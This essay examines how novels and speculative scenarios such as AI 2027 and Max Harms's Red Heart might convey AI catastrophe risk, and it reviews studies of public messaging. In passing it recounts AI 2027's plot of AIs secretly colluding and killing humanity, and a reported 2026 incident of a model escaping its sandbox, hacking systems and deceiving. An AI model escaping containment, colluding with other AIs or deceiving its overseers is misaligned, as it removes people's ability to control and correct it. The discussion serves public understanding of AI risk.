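Max Harms's novel *Red Heart* is about China and artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), a subject that writers who followed Hatfield-Dodds's warning would keep at a distance. Harms, who blogs as Raelifin, works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. His announcement of the book, *Red Heart is Now Available*, is mostly an essay on why fiction persuades. In it, he calls the novel a speculative thriller that respects the laws of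 "physics, psychology, and geopolitics".

Harms accepts that the author has to forecast. Since Harms's previous novel came out in 2018, writing about AI has come to feel less like a theoretical exercise and more like predicting the next few years. Harms also thinks that almost no stories are grounded in the AI that now exists, and that the machines in recent fiction mostly behave like odd humans. A writer needs to know something about how the real systems work to correct that.

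The novel draws on current alignment theory, including some of Harms's own research. This is a sensible choice because the theory may stay relevant, while other parts of the story will soon be out of date. A description of this year's best model may be accurate for only a few months, but the problem of how to build a system that will let people switch it off could remain unsolved through several generations of models. Much of the research is public, so other novelists could use it too, although they would find it harder than Harms would to judge which parts matter.

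Harms advises authors to point out the uncertainty that remains by drawing attention to an open question and encouraging readers to think about it before revealing how the story answers it. Harms believes that a skilled author can help readers seek the truth this way even when the story's answer is wrong. A mistaken forecast would then do less harm, since readers would have practised asking the question and would know that the answer was a guess.

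It helps less with the problem of secrecy, because authors can flag only the gaps they know about. The choice of China may add to the difficulty, since few English-speaking readers could spot a mistake about AI development there. Harms warns that fiction misleads people most easily about things they have not experienced. At a party, Harms once confidently told someone that Disney did not own Disney World, an idea picked up from a science-fiction novel.

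Hatfield-Dodds's warning therefore seems sound for novelists who know the labs only from the news. It applies less strongly to an alignment researcher, who already has some of the knowledge they lack. But the researcher is no longer following the four steps, because the capabilities in the story go beyond any that a group of people has yet lived with.

### The sudden break

Even an author with perfect knowledge of the present would have no AI catastrophe to extrapolate from, because none has happened anywhere. Gibson's saying doesn't help here, because it applies to changes like electric light, which could reach one town decades before another. Human extinction can't happen in one town first, and neither can a permanent loss of human control over the future, because if one town lost control of its machines, people elsewhere could still cut off the power.

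Owen's town may become lonelier and less competent in every chapter and still exist at the end. Utah may relax its checks every year, but it could reimpose them after a scandal. To turn either story into one about catastrophe, the writer has to add something without precedent, such as AI systems that prevent people from taking back control. If people lose control gradually, the writer can extrapolate further, but at some point still has to assert that the loss has become permanent.

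Gibson's experience with *Pattern Recognition* shows how little close observation helps with a break of this kind. He knew lower Manhattan better than anywhere except Vancouver, where he lived, and he was already writing a novel set in the present, but the September 11 attacks still forced him to rework his draft. He could include the attacks because they had already happened and he was still alive.

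One reply is that smaller failures can serve as samples. AI systems already sometimes ignore instructions or do things that their operators discover only later. A writer could start the same four steps from such an incident, finding out who noticed it, how long that took and what they did to fix it. The story would then give the system more power and leave people less time to react. Each element of the disaster would have some precedent, and a sceptic would have to explain why those elements could not occur together on a larger scale.

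Extrapolating from real incidents is a good way to make the beginning of a catastrophe believable, but the writer still has to invent a failure that nobody can repair, because there is no example to copy. In the incidents a writer can study, people survived and kept enough control to investigate what had happened. A larger incident of the same kind would still leave someone able to step in.

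## The argument for speculative fiction

Speculative fiction writers can invent a failure that nobody can repair. In their novels, the software that draws up Ruth's rota can join other systems in taking over the power supply, and the plot can follow the engineers who try too late to stop it. Only speculative fiction can show an AI catastrophe, explain how it came about and convey that it happened to everyone.

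The explanation is the part readers are least able to supply themselves. Most people can picture an empty city, but far fewer could say why a company would keep running a system it had reason to distrust, or how software without a body could hurt anyone. A novelist who is free to invent technology can show both in scenes.

Science fiction writers also have a long history of depicting vast spans of time. The literary scholar Ursula Heise points out in *Climate Stories* that Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) covers two billion years and eighteen human species. In *The Collapse of Western Civilization*, by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, a Chinese historian looks back from 2393 on the damage done by climate change. This narrator gives readers the kind of hindsight they already have when they read a novel about 1914. A novelist who wanted a narrator to look back on human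 extinction would have to use a machine or an alien. Doris Lessing's *Canopus in Argos* novels already tell human history from an alien point of view.

### Making the familiar strange

The theoretical case for speculative fiction starts from the idea that people stop noticing what they see every day. In 1917 the Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky argued that art should make familiar things strange so that people see them properly again. The German playwright Bertolt Brecht developed a similar idea, now usually called estrangement, and took Galileo as his model. Galileo watched a swinging chandelier as if he had not expected it to swing, which helped him work out the rules of its motion.

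In *Things Made Strange*, the film scholar Simon Spiegel explains that Shklovsky hoped people would see things as they are, while Brecht hoped they would realise that things could be otherwise. Writers worried about AI could use both effects. Readers who look at a chatbot as Galileo looked at the chandelier may start to wonder how it works, and if they realise that the race between AI companies is the result of decisions, they may ask for different ones.

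Darko Suvin builds on this idea in *Estrangement and Cognition* (2014, a reprint of a 1979 chapter), which calls science fiction "the literature of cognitive estrangement". The estrangement comes from a "novum", something new in the story that doesn't exist in the author's world. "Cognitive" means that readers can reason about the novum, including its causes and effects. A flying carpet in a folktale fails this test because the story ignores gravity and doesn't explain how the carpet stays up. By the same standard, a story about an AI catastrophe should let readers follow how one event led to the next, rather than have a machine turn evil without explanation.

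Suvin does not think science fiction has to predict anything. He considers stories that add a single new gadget to a familiar world a lower stage of the genre, and *Avogadro Corp* is roughly such a story. He thinks twentieth-century science fiction at its best became "a diagnosis, a warning, a call to understanding and action". In *Science Fiction and the Novum* (1977), he adds that newness depends on when the author is writing. A computer that could hold a conversation was a novum when Max Harms began writing about AI, but a novelist starting today would need a different one.

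Reactions to Suvin's definition, friendly and hostile, have shaped the study of science fiction for four decades, according to *The “Suvin Event”* (Canavan, 2016). Spiegel argues that the genre mostly does the reverse of what Suvin describes. Teleportation is as impossible today as a witch's spell, but *Star Trek* makes it look like technology, and viewers accept it. Making the strange familiar in this way then allows science fiction to make familiar things strange. In the film *Soylent Green* (1973), set in an overcrowded New York, a detective investigating a killing in a luxury flat runs tap water over his hands and smells the soap with something close to ecstasy, and viewers notice a comfort they had long taken for granted.

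A novel about AI could use the same device. Suppose a survivor in 2031 finds one of Ruth's old rotas, on which she had crossed out a shift and written in another name. The survivor can hardly believe that a hospital scheduler could once overrule the software with a pen. Readers who had never thought of this as a power might realize that they still have it.

Fiction can estrange readers without speculative elements, however. Spiegel notes that Brecht's own plays contain nothing impossible, and the woman who stared at the fish in Gibson's anecdote needed no invented technology. In *How Can Fiction Predict a Future That's Already Happening?*, the novelist Andromeda Romano-Lax still argues for choosing another time, because the present is so full of familiar things that it often blinds people, while a half-familiar world can provoke them into looking again. She was explaining her novel about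 a care robot that threatens an immigrant nurse's livelihood, and she says the book's true subjects include immigration and labour. Those subjects exist today, so she could have set the novel in the present, but a novelist writing about an AI catastrophe does not have that choice.

### Amitav Ghosh on improbable disasters

The Indian novelist Amitav Ghosh thinks realist novels have particular trouble with disasters. On 17 March 1978, a tornado struck north Delhi, the first recorded there. It killed at least 30 people and injured 700. Ghosh, then a student, had taken a road he rarely used, and crouched on a balcony while bicycles, lampposts and whole tea stalls flew past. In *The Great Derangement* (2016), he recalls that he kept the newspaper cuttings for years and repeatedly tried to put a tornado into a novel, but never managed it. If he had come across such a scene in someone else's book,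 he would have taken it for the last resort of a writer who had run out of ideas.

He traces the problem to the origins of the modern novel, which he calls the twin of the mathematical idea of probability. Older works such as *The Arabian Nights* leap from one extraordinary event to the next. Realist novelists depend on unusual events too, but hide them among everyday details. As a result, an event only slightly unlikely in life, such as running into a long-lost childhood friend, can seem wildly unlikely in a novel. Writers who include something stranger risk being banished from the "mansion" of serious fiction to "outhouses" such as horror and science fiction.

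Readers of a realist novel do not judge events as a forecaster would. Christiano's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover within a year is far higher than the chance of a tornado on any particular road in Delhi. Yet many readers would feel cheated if AI took over the world late in a quiet novel about hospital rotas. The same readers would have expected it if the publisher had sold the book as science fiction.

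Ghosh does not recommend science fiction, though. He argues that climate change is happening in this world and at this time, while science fiction takes place somewhere else. He told Paulson (2017), in *Where's the Great “Climate Change Novel”?*, that he knew of many books and films in which New York floods in the future, but not one story about Hurricane Sandy, which had flooded the city in 2012. In his view, future settings let people avoid a problem they already have, and encourage them to group climate change with vampires and extraterrestrials.

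Heise thinks Ghosh takes science fiction's other worlds too literally, because the genre always uses an imagined time to address the audience's own. Science fiction already handles huge scales, improbable events and characters who aren't human, so she sees no reason to worry if literary novels don't. She also points to Nathaniel Rich's *Odds Against Tomorrow*, a novel that came remarkably close to describing Hurricane Sandy. It was already in proof when the storm struck and needed only minor edits afterwards.

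Vandana Singh, a physicist who writes science fiction, makes a similar objection in *Strange Horizons*. At a library book club Singh attended, the other readers loved *Flight Behavior*, Barbara Kingsolver's realist novel about climate change, but had no idea how severe the crisis was or that social and economic forces had created it. Singh blames the general silence about climate change more than the novel. One remembered discussion is weak evidence, but readers could similarly enjoy a contemporary novel about AI risk without learning that there is a danger.

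Other critics question Ghosh's account of literary history. The New York Review of Books notes that he leaves out the coal-choked fog at the start of *Bleak House* and the mines of *Germinal*, though its reviewer thinks Ghosh's main intuition was correct. Sadia Abbas thinks he should have questioned the whole division between literary and genre fiction, as Kazuo Ishiguro has done by writing detective, fantasy and science fiction novels.

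Ghosh told Brady (2019), in *The Uncanniness of Climate Change*, that he eventually got his tornado into *Gun Island* (2019). The novel begins with the legend of a merchant fleeing a snake goddess, and The New Republic's *The Disaster Novelist* argues that Ghosh had to break with realism to convey the catastrophe. The shortage he complained of has also eased. Mokkil's *The End Of The World As We Knew It* quotes him in a later interview as seeing a "huge outpouring" of writing and art about the climate crisis since 2016.

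His complaint about future settings applies less to AI catastrophe than to climate change. A novelist who sets a flood in 2100 could have written about one that has already happened, but any novel about human extinction has to invent it. A more serious worry is that a story about an AI takeover could easily be grouped with stories about vampires and extraterrestrials.

### Harms's reasons for expecting fiction to persuade

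Showing readers a catastrophe does little good if they stop reading or forget what they read. In the essay that announced *Red Heart*, Harms gives five reasons to expect that fiction can change minds, often more powerfully than nonfiction. Harms bases them on general reasoning about how people think and reports no experiments.

The first argument is that detail makes a claim feel true. Psychologists have found that people sometimes judge a specific statement more likely than a general one that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. For example, "AI takes over by 2040 after a company ignores its own safety team" may sound more convincing than "AI takes over by 2040", but it can't be more likely, because it covers only some of the ways a takeover could happen. Harms suspects that people take detail as a sign that the speaker has dealt with the real world.

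Readers are also less defensive about stories, because an essayist who disagrees with them can seem like an opponent in a way that a character doesn't. Harms wrote several kinds of Chinese communist for *Red Heart* without feeling any need to refute communism. Stories also hold attention for longer. Someone can read 300 pages of a thriller in a weekend, but most people never read that many consecutive pages of dry nonfiction. Stories are memorable too, because people respond more to excitement and humor than to statistics.

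Finally, speculative fiction lets a writer decide facts that are still disputed in reality. People disagree about whether some current AI models really want power or are only playing a role. A novelist can choose one answer for a book and explore what follows.

Only this last freedom, to decree that an AI system escapes control, clearly favours speculative fiction. A good contemporary novel about Ruth could be just as detailed, gripping and memorable, and readers would be no more defensive about it. The five reasons are therefore mainly an argument for writing stories of any kind.

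Harms does have testimony from readers. Several people who work on AI safety have said his earlier novel *Crystal Society* alerted them to the risk. A commenter on the essay wrote that the novel's trilogy had helped them grasp a few important concepts and led them to the work of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for writing about superintelligence. But readers unmoved by a novel have little reason to tell its author. Another commenter pointed out that fiction tends to persuade best when it isn't openly trying to teach, and that a bad story is excruciating while a bad essay is usually still readable.

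Readers who want a story based on current AI may also struggle to find one. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, Jo Lindsay Walton's study of about a decade of short science fiction, gives some support to Harms's complaint that almost no such stories exist. Walton found that most authors were still asking twentieth-century questions, such as whether a machine can feel, fall in love or rebel. Even Hugh Howey's story "Machine Learning" (2018) is mainly about robots who build a space elevator and rise up against their masters. Walton makes a similar point about Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, whose robot narrator explains herself all the time. Experts struggle to explain the decisions of real machine-learning systems, because the patterns these systems pick up from data do not translate easily into rules that people can understand.

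Stories like these could leave the public watching for the wrong signs. People who expect a dangerous AI to be a resentful slave may see nothing to fear in one that is cheerful and useful. Walton goes further than Harms and asks whether science fiction is an especially bad way to think about AI, partly because tales of robot uprisings draw attention away from less human-like harms, such as unfair automated decisions. The speculative novelist Karen Langston also wants to set doomsday plots aside. In *Proximity is an Active Ingredient*, Langston argues that speculative fiction gets its force from the nearness of what it imagines, and prefers effects of AI that seem more plausible.

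### *AI 2027* as a test case

*AI 2027* shows how much speculative writing can achieve without most of what people expect from a novel. Kokotajlo and his colleagues published it as a website in April 2025. The AI systems are its only named characters. The main actors are the United States and China, their leading AI companies (OpenBrain and DeepCent), and a series of increasingly capable models.

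OpenBrain uses its models to speed up its own research, and China steals one of them. A newer model, Agent-4, then turns out to be working against the company's intentions, and the news leaks. The reader can then choose between two endings.

In the "race" ending, China is only months behind, so OpenBrain makes half-hearted repairs and carries on. The American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to design a joint successor that serves their own interests. Robots spread, the economy grows very fast and people become rich. Once humans are in the way, the AI releases a plague and sends drones after the survivors. It keeps some engineered creatures that are to humans roughly what corgis are to wolves. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain uses its lead over China to build a less powerful but more transparent model. That model's successors become superintelligent but remain under control, and humanity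 expands into space alongside them.

The race ending of *AI 2027* shows readers the catastrophe, why each side kept going and what happened to everyone, all of which contemporary fiction has to leave out. The ending also conflicts with the suggestion that any contemporary novel could depict humanity's last year, since a world full of new robots and sudden wealth would look very little like 2025. But *AI 2027* is far from the book Petrolati asked for, because it says a good deal about economic growth and almost nothing about how it would feel to be a nurse, a parent or a programmer during these events.

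The page quickly drew a large audience despite having no characters, and Harms has met many laypeople who read the whole thing and would never have finished a technical paper half as long. Neither fact shows whether the page changed anyone's mind. Unlike a first novel by an unknown writer, the website was also free, and its lead author had a record of forecasts to point to.

Sceptics called *AI 2027* science fiction, and by 2026 some readers were using that label more constructively, to ask which premises the plot depends on. Both endings assume that AI can improve itself until it far exceeds human abilities. The slowdown ending also assumes that people can control such a system if they take more care. If they can't, the cautious choice in the story may only delay extinction, and the safe course would be not to build superintelligence at all. A story about a choice needs two different outcomes,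 so readers should ask whether *AI 2027* includes the happier one because it seemed likely or because the plot called for it.

### Fictional evidence and film clichés

Yudkowsky raised a more general objection in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he tried to discuss advanced AI, people often brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, treating the films almost as historical cases. But events in a story happen because an author chose them, so they are not evidence of how likely such events are in reality. A forecaster can assign probabilities to many outcomes, while a storyteller normally has to pick one and present it as fact. The audience may then give that outcome far too much weight and neglect the others.

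The objection applies fully to any novel about an AI catastrophe, including a carefully researched one. Harms's point about the conjunction fallacy strengthens the objection, because the details that make a story convincing also make it less likely to come true.

Yet Yudkowsky also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction. According to Harms, several AI researchers have credited it with drawing them into work on existential risk. Another commenter on Harms's essay recalls that at a 2014 reunion of a group that teaches reasoning skills, about half the players in a game said they were there because of the book. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's warning, because a story can lead people to a subject without being evidence about it, provided they then look for evidence elsewhere.

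The Seismic Foundation, which works on public understanding of AI, worries that fiction can also make people believe too little, because film clichés make an AI takeover seem unreal. As with Ghosh's box of vampires, people who dismiss the risk for this reason are reasoning badly, since a film about killer robots is no more evidence against a takeover than for one. Novelists can avoid the clichés by writing about, for example, a system that writes polite emails and gradually acquires more permissions. Such a system is unlikely to remind readers of *The Terminator*, and it is closer to the AI that people now use.

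Harms accepts that nearly everything that makes fiction persuasive can also spread falsehoods, and places the responsibility on authors, whose work should leave readers better at predicting the real world. Films have instead left many people believing that a silencer makes a gun quiet. Harms does not object to dragons, or to plucky rebels fighting an evil empire, as long as the audience can tell that the author is simplifying on purpose.

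Harms's advice to raise an open question before answering it would suit Ruth's story. Two engineers could argue over whether the assistant hid an error or just made one, and the author could wait a few chapters to settle it. The choice of endings in *AI 2027* works similarly, because readers have to consider what OpenBrain should do before they find out what follows.

But readers may believe a guess even when the story marks it as one. Harms admits that well-written fiction can feel real even when its author says plainly that it is untrue, as the mistake about Disney World showed. Readers may remember the takeover and forget the engineers' doubts. An afterword that separates what the author invented from what researchers have observed would let them check what they remember.

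## Showing extinction or showing harms people already know

A novelist who can show AI ending humanity may still choose not to. Some campaigners who fear that outcome prefer to talk to the public about lost jobs and harmed children, because they think people turn away from talk of extinction. This approach favours contemporary fiction, which can show familiar harms but not the end of humanity. Researchers have tested versions of it using slogans, headlines, articles, very short stories and a public talk, but not novels.

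### The case for familiar harms

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) observes that politicians act on problems voters rank highly, and voters do not rank AI highly. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of the paper's four authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents placed AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. All four authors want policies that reduce the risk of extinction, but the paper argues that warnings of extinction are unlikely to make voters rank AI higher, for three psychological reasons.

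People avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory in social psychology, such reminders make people cling to their existing beliefs and dismiss whatever brought death to mind. The paper expects the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", also the title of a 2025 book about superintelligence by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, to catch people's attention and then put them off. It adds that AI safety researchers are poor judges of how the public will react, because early warnings of mortal danger did move them to act.

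People also underestimate anything that keeps doubling. In an old story, a maharajah agrees to put one grain on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on, without realising that the last square alone will need about nine quintillion. Readers who expect steady progress may likewise find the runaway acceleration in *AI 2027* unrealistic and stop taking the scenario seriously.

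Finally, people engage more with information that touches their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Google searches seem to fit this explanation. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare even after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement about the risk in May 2023. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. The news was then covering the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and the lawsuit that followed.

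Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about harms to jobs and children, then link them to rules that would also help against larger harms. Anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, might lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and legal liability for developers. Regulators could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems. They admit that the anger might instead lead only to an age limit on chatbots.

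The psychological argument is weaker than it sounds. The authors say they inferred it from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate in messages about AI. The popularity of crime novels also suggests that readers will tolerate a lot of death in a story.

People also worry about more than themselves. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?*, a study of 16 concerns about AI, reports that 55% of participants were highly concerned about effects on society, and only 2.4% were more worried about themselves than about society. Similarly, in Seismic's own survey, one of the two groups that Trippenbach and colleagues consider easiest to mobilise, the "World Guardians", worries about future generations while feeling that its own jobs are fairly safe.

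### A test of eighteen messages

In October 2025 the team tested its advice on 1,063 people in the United States. It wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On average, each person saw each message about three times.

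This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating every message highly. A message scores well if respondents pick it as best more often than as worst, and about zero if they pick it as best and as worst equally often.

Messages about jobs did best. Messages about children also did well, and their results varied least from one message to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

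One of the mental health messages was a one-sentence story, told by someone whose AI therapist had been good until it made them doubt what was real. It did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme. The paper concludes that plain statements of a tangible risk work better than vivid but detached storytelling. A single sentence has no room to develop a character or a plot, so this is weak evidence about novels, but it suggests that putting a message in the form of a story is not enough to make it persuasive.

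The ranking has limits too. Respondents had to choose between themes, so someone who picked a message about jobs over one about extinction may have found both alarming. They also reported only what they thought would make them act, and the team did not check whether they then signed anything or changed their beliefs about AI. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

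The same researchers wrote the messages and recommend the strategy that won. They acknowledge that they could test only a few of the many possible messages, and a different one about extinction might have done better. A novelist also has an advantage over a slogan writer, because by the time humanity is in danger, readers may have spent two hundred pages with some of the people who will die.

### What a real escape did to the argument

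Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test almost a year before rogue AI became a regular subject in the news. In July and August 2026 the research company Engagious tested messages about AI risk on groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moving to catastrophe and finally to regulation. This recommendation is consistent with the case for showing familiar harms.

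In the first round, familiar harms did not make catastrophe believable. The script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and a danger that had sounded like guesswork in July now seemed real to them.

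Participants in the second round also started talking about science fiction, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and some episodes of *Star Trek*. The new script may have prompted this, since it acknowledged that the risk sounded like Hollywood. Engagious thinks the films gave people a familiar reference point. Seismic fears that such films make people dismiss the danger, but that does not seem to have happened here.

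The summary gives no scores or number of participants. The script also changed in other ways between the rounds, so the incident may not account for all of the improvement. For instance, Engagious dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe about themselves, and argued instead that AI is dehumanising.

A novelist could follow the order of the second script by opening Ruth's story with the understaffed ward, then having her hear about the Hugging Face incident on the radio, and only then extrapolating to a failure that nobody can repair.

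By the autumn, many more people had heard warnings like these. On 9 October, Here & Now's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026) said that over the previous month or so the world "seems to be waking up" to the idea that rogue AI could kill everyone. A day earlier, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll in which about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers.

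Action on loss of control thus drew as much support as action on jobs when people could support both. This does not overturn the earlier ranking, because the poll did not make people choose between the two, and "keeping AI under human control" is a gentler phrase than "human extinction". The Argument's survey of voters also showed that people can think extinction likely without treating AI as a top issue. But writers in late 2026 have less reason than they did in 2025 to assume that the public will not listen.

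Familiar harms do not always call for contemporary fiction. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, who was most worried about losing jobs to AI, including his own. He said he could "just see" self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock. Unemployment is one of the oldest fears about machines, but a novel that opened with that scene would be speculative because it hasn't happened yet.

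### One victim or many

Extinction poses another problem for storytellers, because it happens to everyone and people often respond more strongly to one person than to a crowd. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a widespread belief that people will spend more to save identified victims than the same number of unidentified ones. For example, a town might pay almost anything to rescue a trapped miner after years of refusing to pay for safety inspections.

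For an honours thesis, Tabi Ward led a study of whether something similar applies to AI risk. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that the team wrote short stories about risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

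Concern rose whichever story people read, and it rose more when the story had an individual victim. The difference was statistically significant but small (0.06 on the study's measure of concern, p = 0.016). Readers also rated the stories about individuals as more vivid. After the team adjusted for vividness and for how controllable the risk seemed, the difference shrank to 0.02, which could easily be due to chance. Vividness accounted for nearly all of the reduction.

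The team concluded that individual victims increase concern because they make a risk vivid. That is plausible, but the team did not vary vividness separately from the type of victim, so something else about the stories could explain the increase. The team drafted the stories with a June 2023 version of ChatGPT and had posted its results online by June 2024. The data are public, but no journal article seems to have followed.

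The most compelling story was about an individual victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was hypothetical and set in the future, whereas the others came from news reports. If people responded mainly to harms they knew to be real, this story should have been at a disadvantage. Readers apparently don't need to have heard of a danger before, as long as they can picture what it does to someone.

This complicates the preference for present-day stories but does not reverse it. A nerve agent is more frightening than a deepfake whatever the story's setting, and Ward's team did not write a present-day version of the same attack for comparison. People also already know what poison does, so only its designer was unfamiliar. Readers would find an AI takeover much harder to imagine. In the test of 18 messages, weapons of mass destruction also did better than existential risk.

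The post calls individual victims "a particular challenge" for anyone describing existential risks, because billions of people would be victims but nobody is one yet. In this respect the identifiable-victim effect favours speculative fiction, since no true story has a victim of an AI takeover but a novelist can invent one. Ruth could be that victim if the novel follows her through the last week of human control and shows the larger event only where it affects her.

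Vividness may not lead to action, though. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a climate change experiment in which letters from imagined future people stirred readers' emotions but did not make them more willing to act. A letter from the reader's own future child worked no better than one from a stranger.

### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Some critics worry that extinction stories, even if they work, draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Walton has this worry about stories of robot uprisings, and specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* raised the same concern. One of them pointed out that superintelligence is easy to talk about because writers have told such vivid stories about it, but that this does not make it the greatest risk.

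*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, another five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third five about benefits. A control group read none.

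The headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

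Summing up the result in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also finds that attention to AI's immediate problems has not fallen as talk of extinction has spread, and in some cases has grown.

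The two findings answer only part of the objection. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the experiments are evidence against individual readers being distracted, but notes that talk of extinction could still affect which problems institutions fund, study or regulate. A novelist therefore has little reason to fear that readers of a book about extinction will stop caring about patients on understaffed wards. But if a publisher wants only one novel about AI this year, a book about extinction could take the place of one about the wards.

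### A talk and a packet of articles

If most people reject talk of extinction out of hand, a lecture based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should change few minds. Soares gave one at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 discussing the subject with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and put counterarguments to him. The two then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies continue largely unimpeded.

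Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by only one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and about six in ten people gave the same answer twice. Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised them.

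The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about human extinction, and many were worried before they arrived. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question. Some people in the audience may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who is one of the study's two authors. The study shows that a direct argument about extinction can move people who are willing to hear it, but not how it would affect someone who came across it by chance.

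Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, come closer to testing that. They recruited Americans through a website that pays research participants. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change anyone's views in a single session, they gave a separate group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other large-scale harms. They analysed the answers of the 97 people who passed a reading test.

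After reading the packet, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues reported Bayes factors of about 147,000 for the first change and 37 for the second, meaning the data were that many times more likely if views had changed than if they had not.

The packet clearly made people think worse of AI, but it was unclear whether it made them more likely to expect humans to lose control of AI, the outcome that AI safety researchers fear most. The researchers had asked different questions about control before and after the reading, to avoid repetition, and this may have hidden a shift. The group was also fairly small.

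The talk and the packet were nonfiction, and neither study included a story for comparison. A speaker can state a conclusion and defend it against questions, but readers of a novel have to work out which parts of the plot the author believes.

### Raising concern and conveying catastrophe

Most of these studies measured how worried people were or which messages they preferred, but people can become more worried about AI without understanding what a catastrophe would involve. In Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, participants rated how significant various outcomes would be if they happened. They rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, although human extinction would kill everyone and eliminate every job.

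The rating scale may partly explain this, since ten points leave little room between a very bad outcome and the worst possible one. Some people may also have thought extinction so unlikely that they gave its consequences little thought. Either way, campaigners could not tell from a rise in concern alone whether anyone had grasped how much worse extinction would be.

A reader who commented on *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* argued that concern is worth measuring only if people have understood something true about the world. Ward's team took no position on whether more concern is good, and suggested that the television series *Chernobyl* may have made people too afraid of nuclear power.

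Suppose two people read different novels about Ruth. In the first, a patient dies on the understaffed ward, and the reader signs a petition demanding that a nurse check every rota. In the second, the software goes on to take over the power supply and then everything else. Its reader doesn't sign a petition, but can explain why nobody could switch the system off. The first novel is the success by the standard of the 18-message test, which was designed to find what would make people act, but a writer who wanted to convey AI catastrophe would rather have written the second.

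Whether showing extinction or showing familiar harms does more good depends partly on which policies are needed. Participants in the Engagious groups, whether or not they feared a catastrophe, supported six proposed measures, including a compulsory "kill switch" and a duty to report worrying incidents. In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. If measures like these would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, the public may not need to understand it, and Trippenbach and colleagues' advice seems sound.

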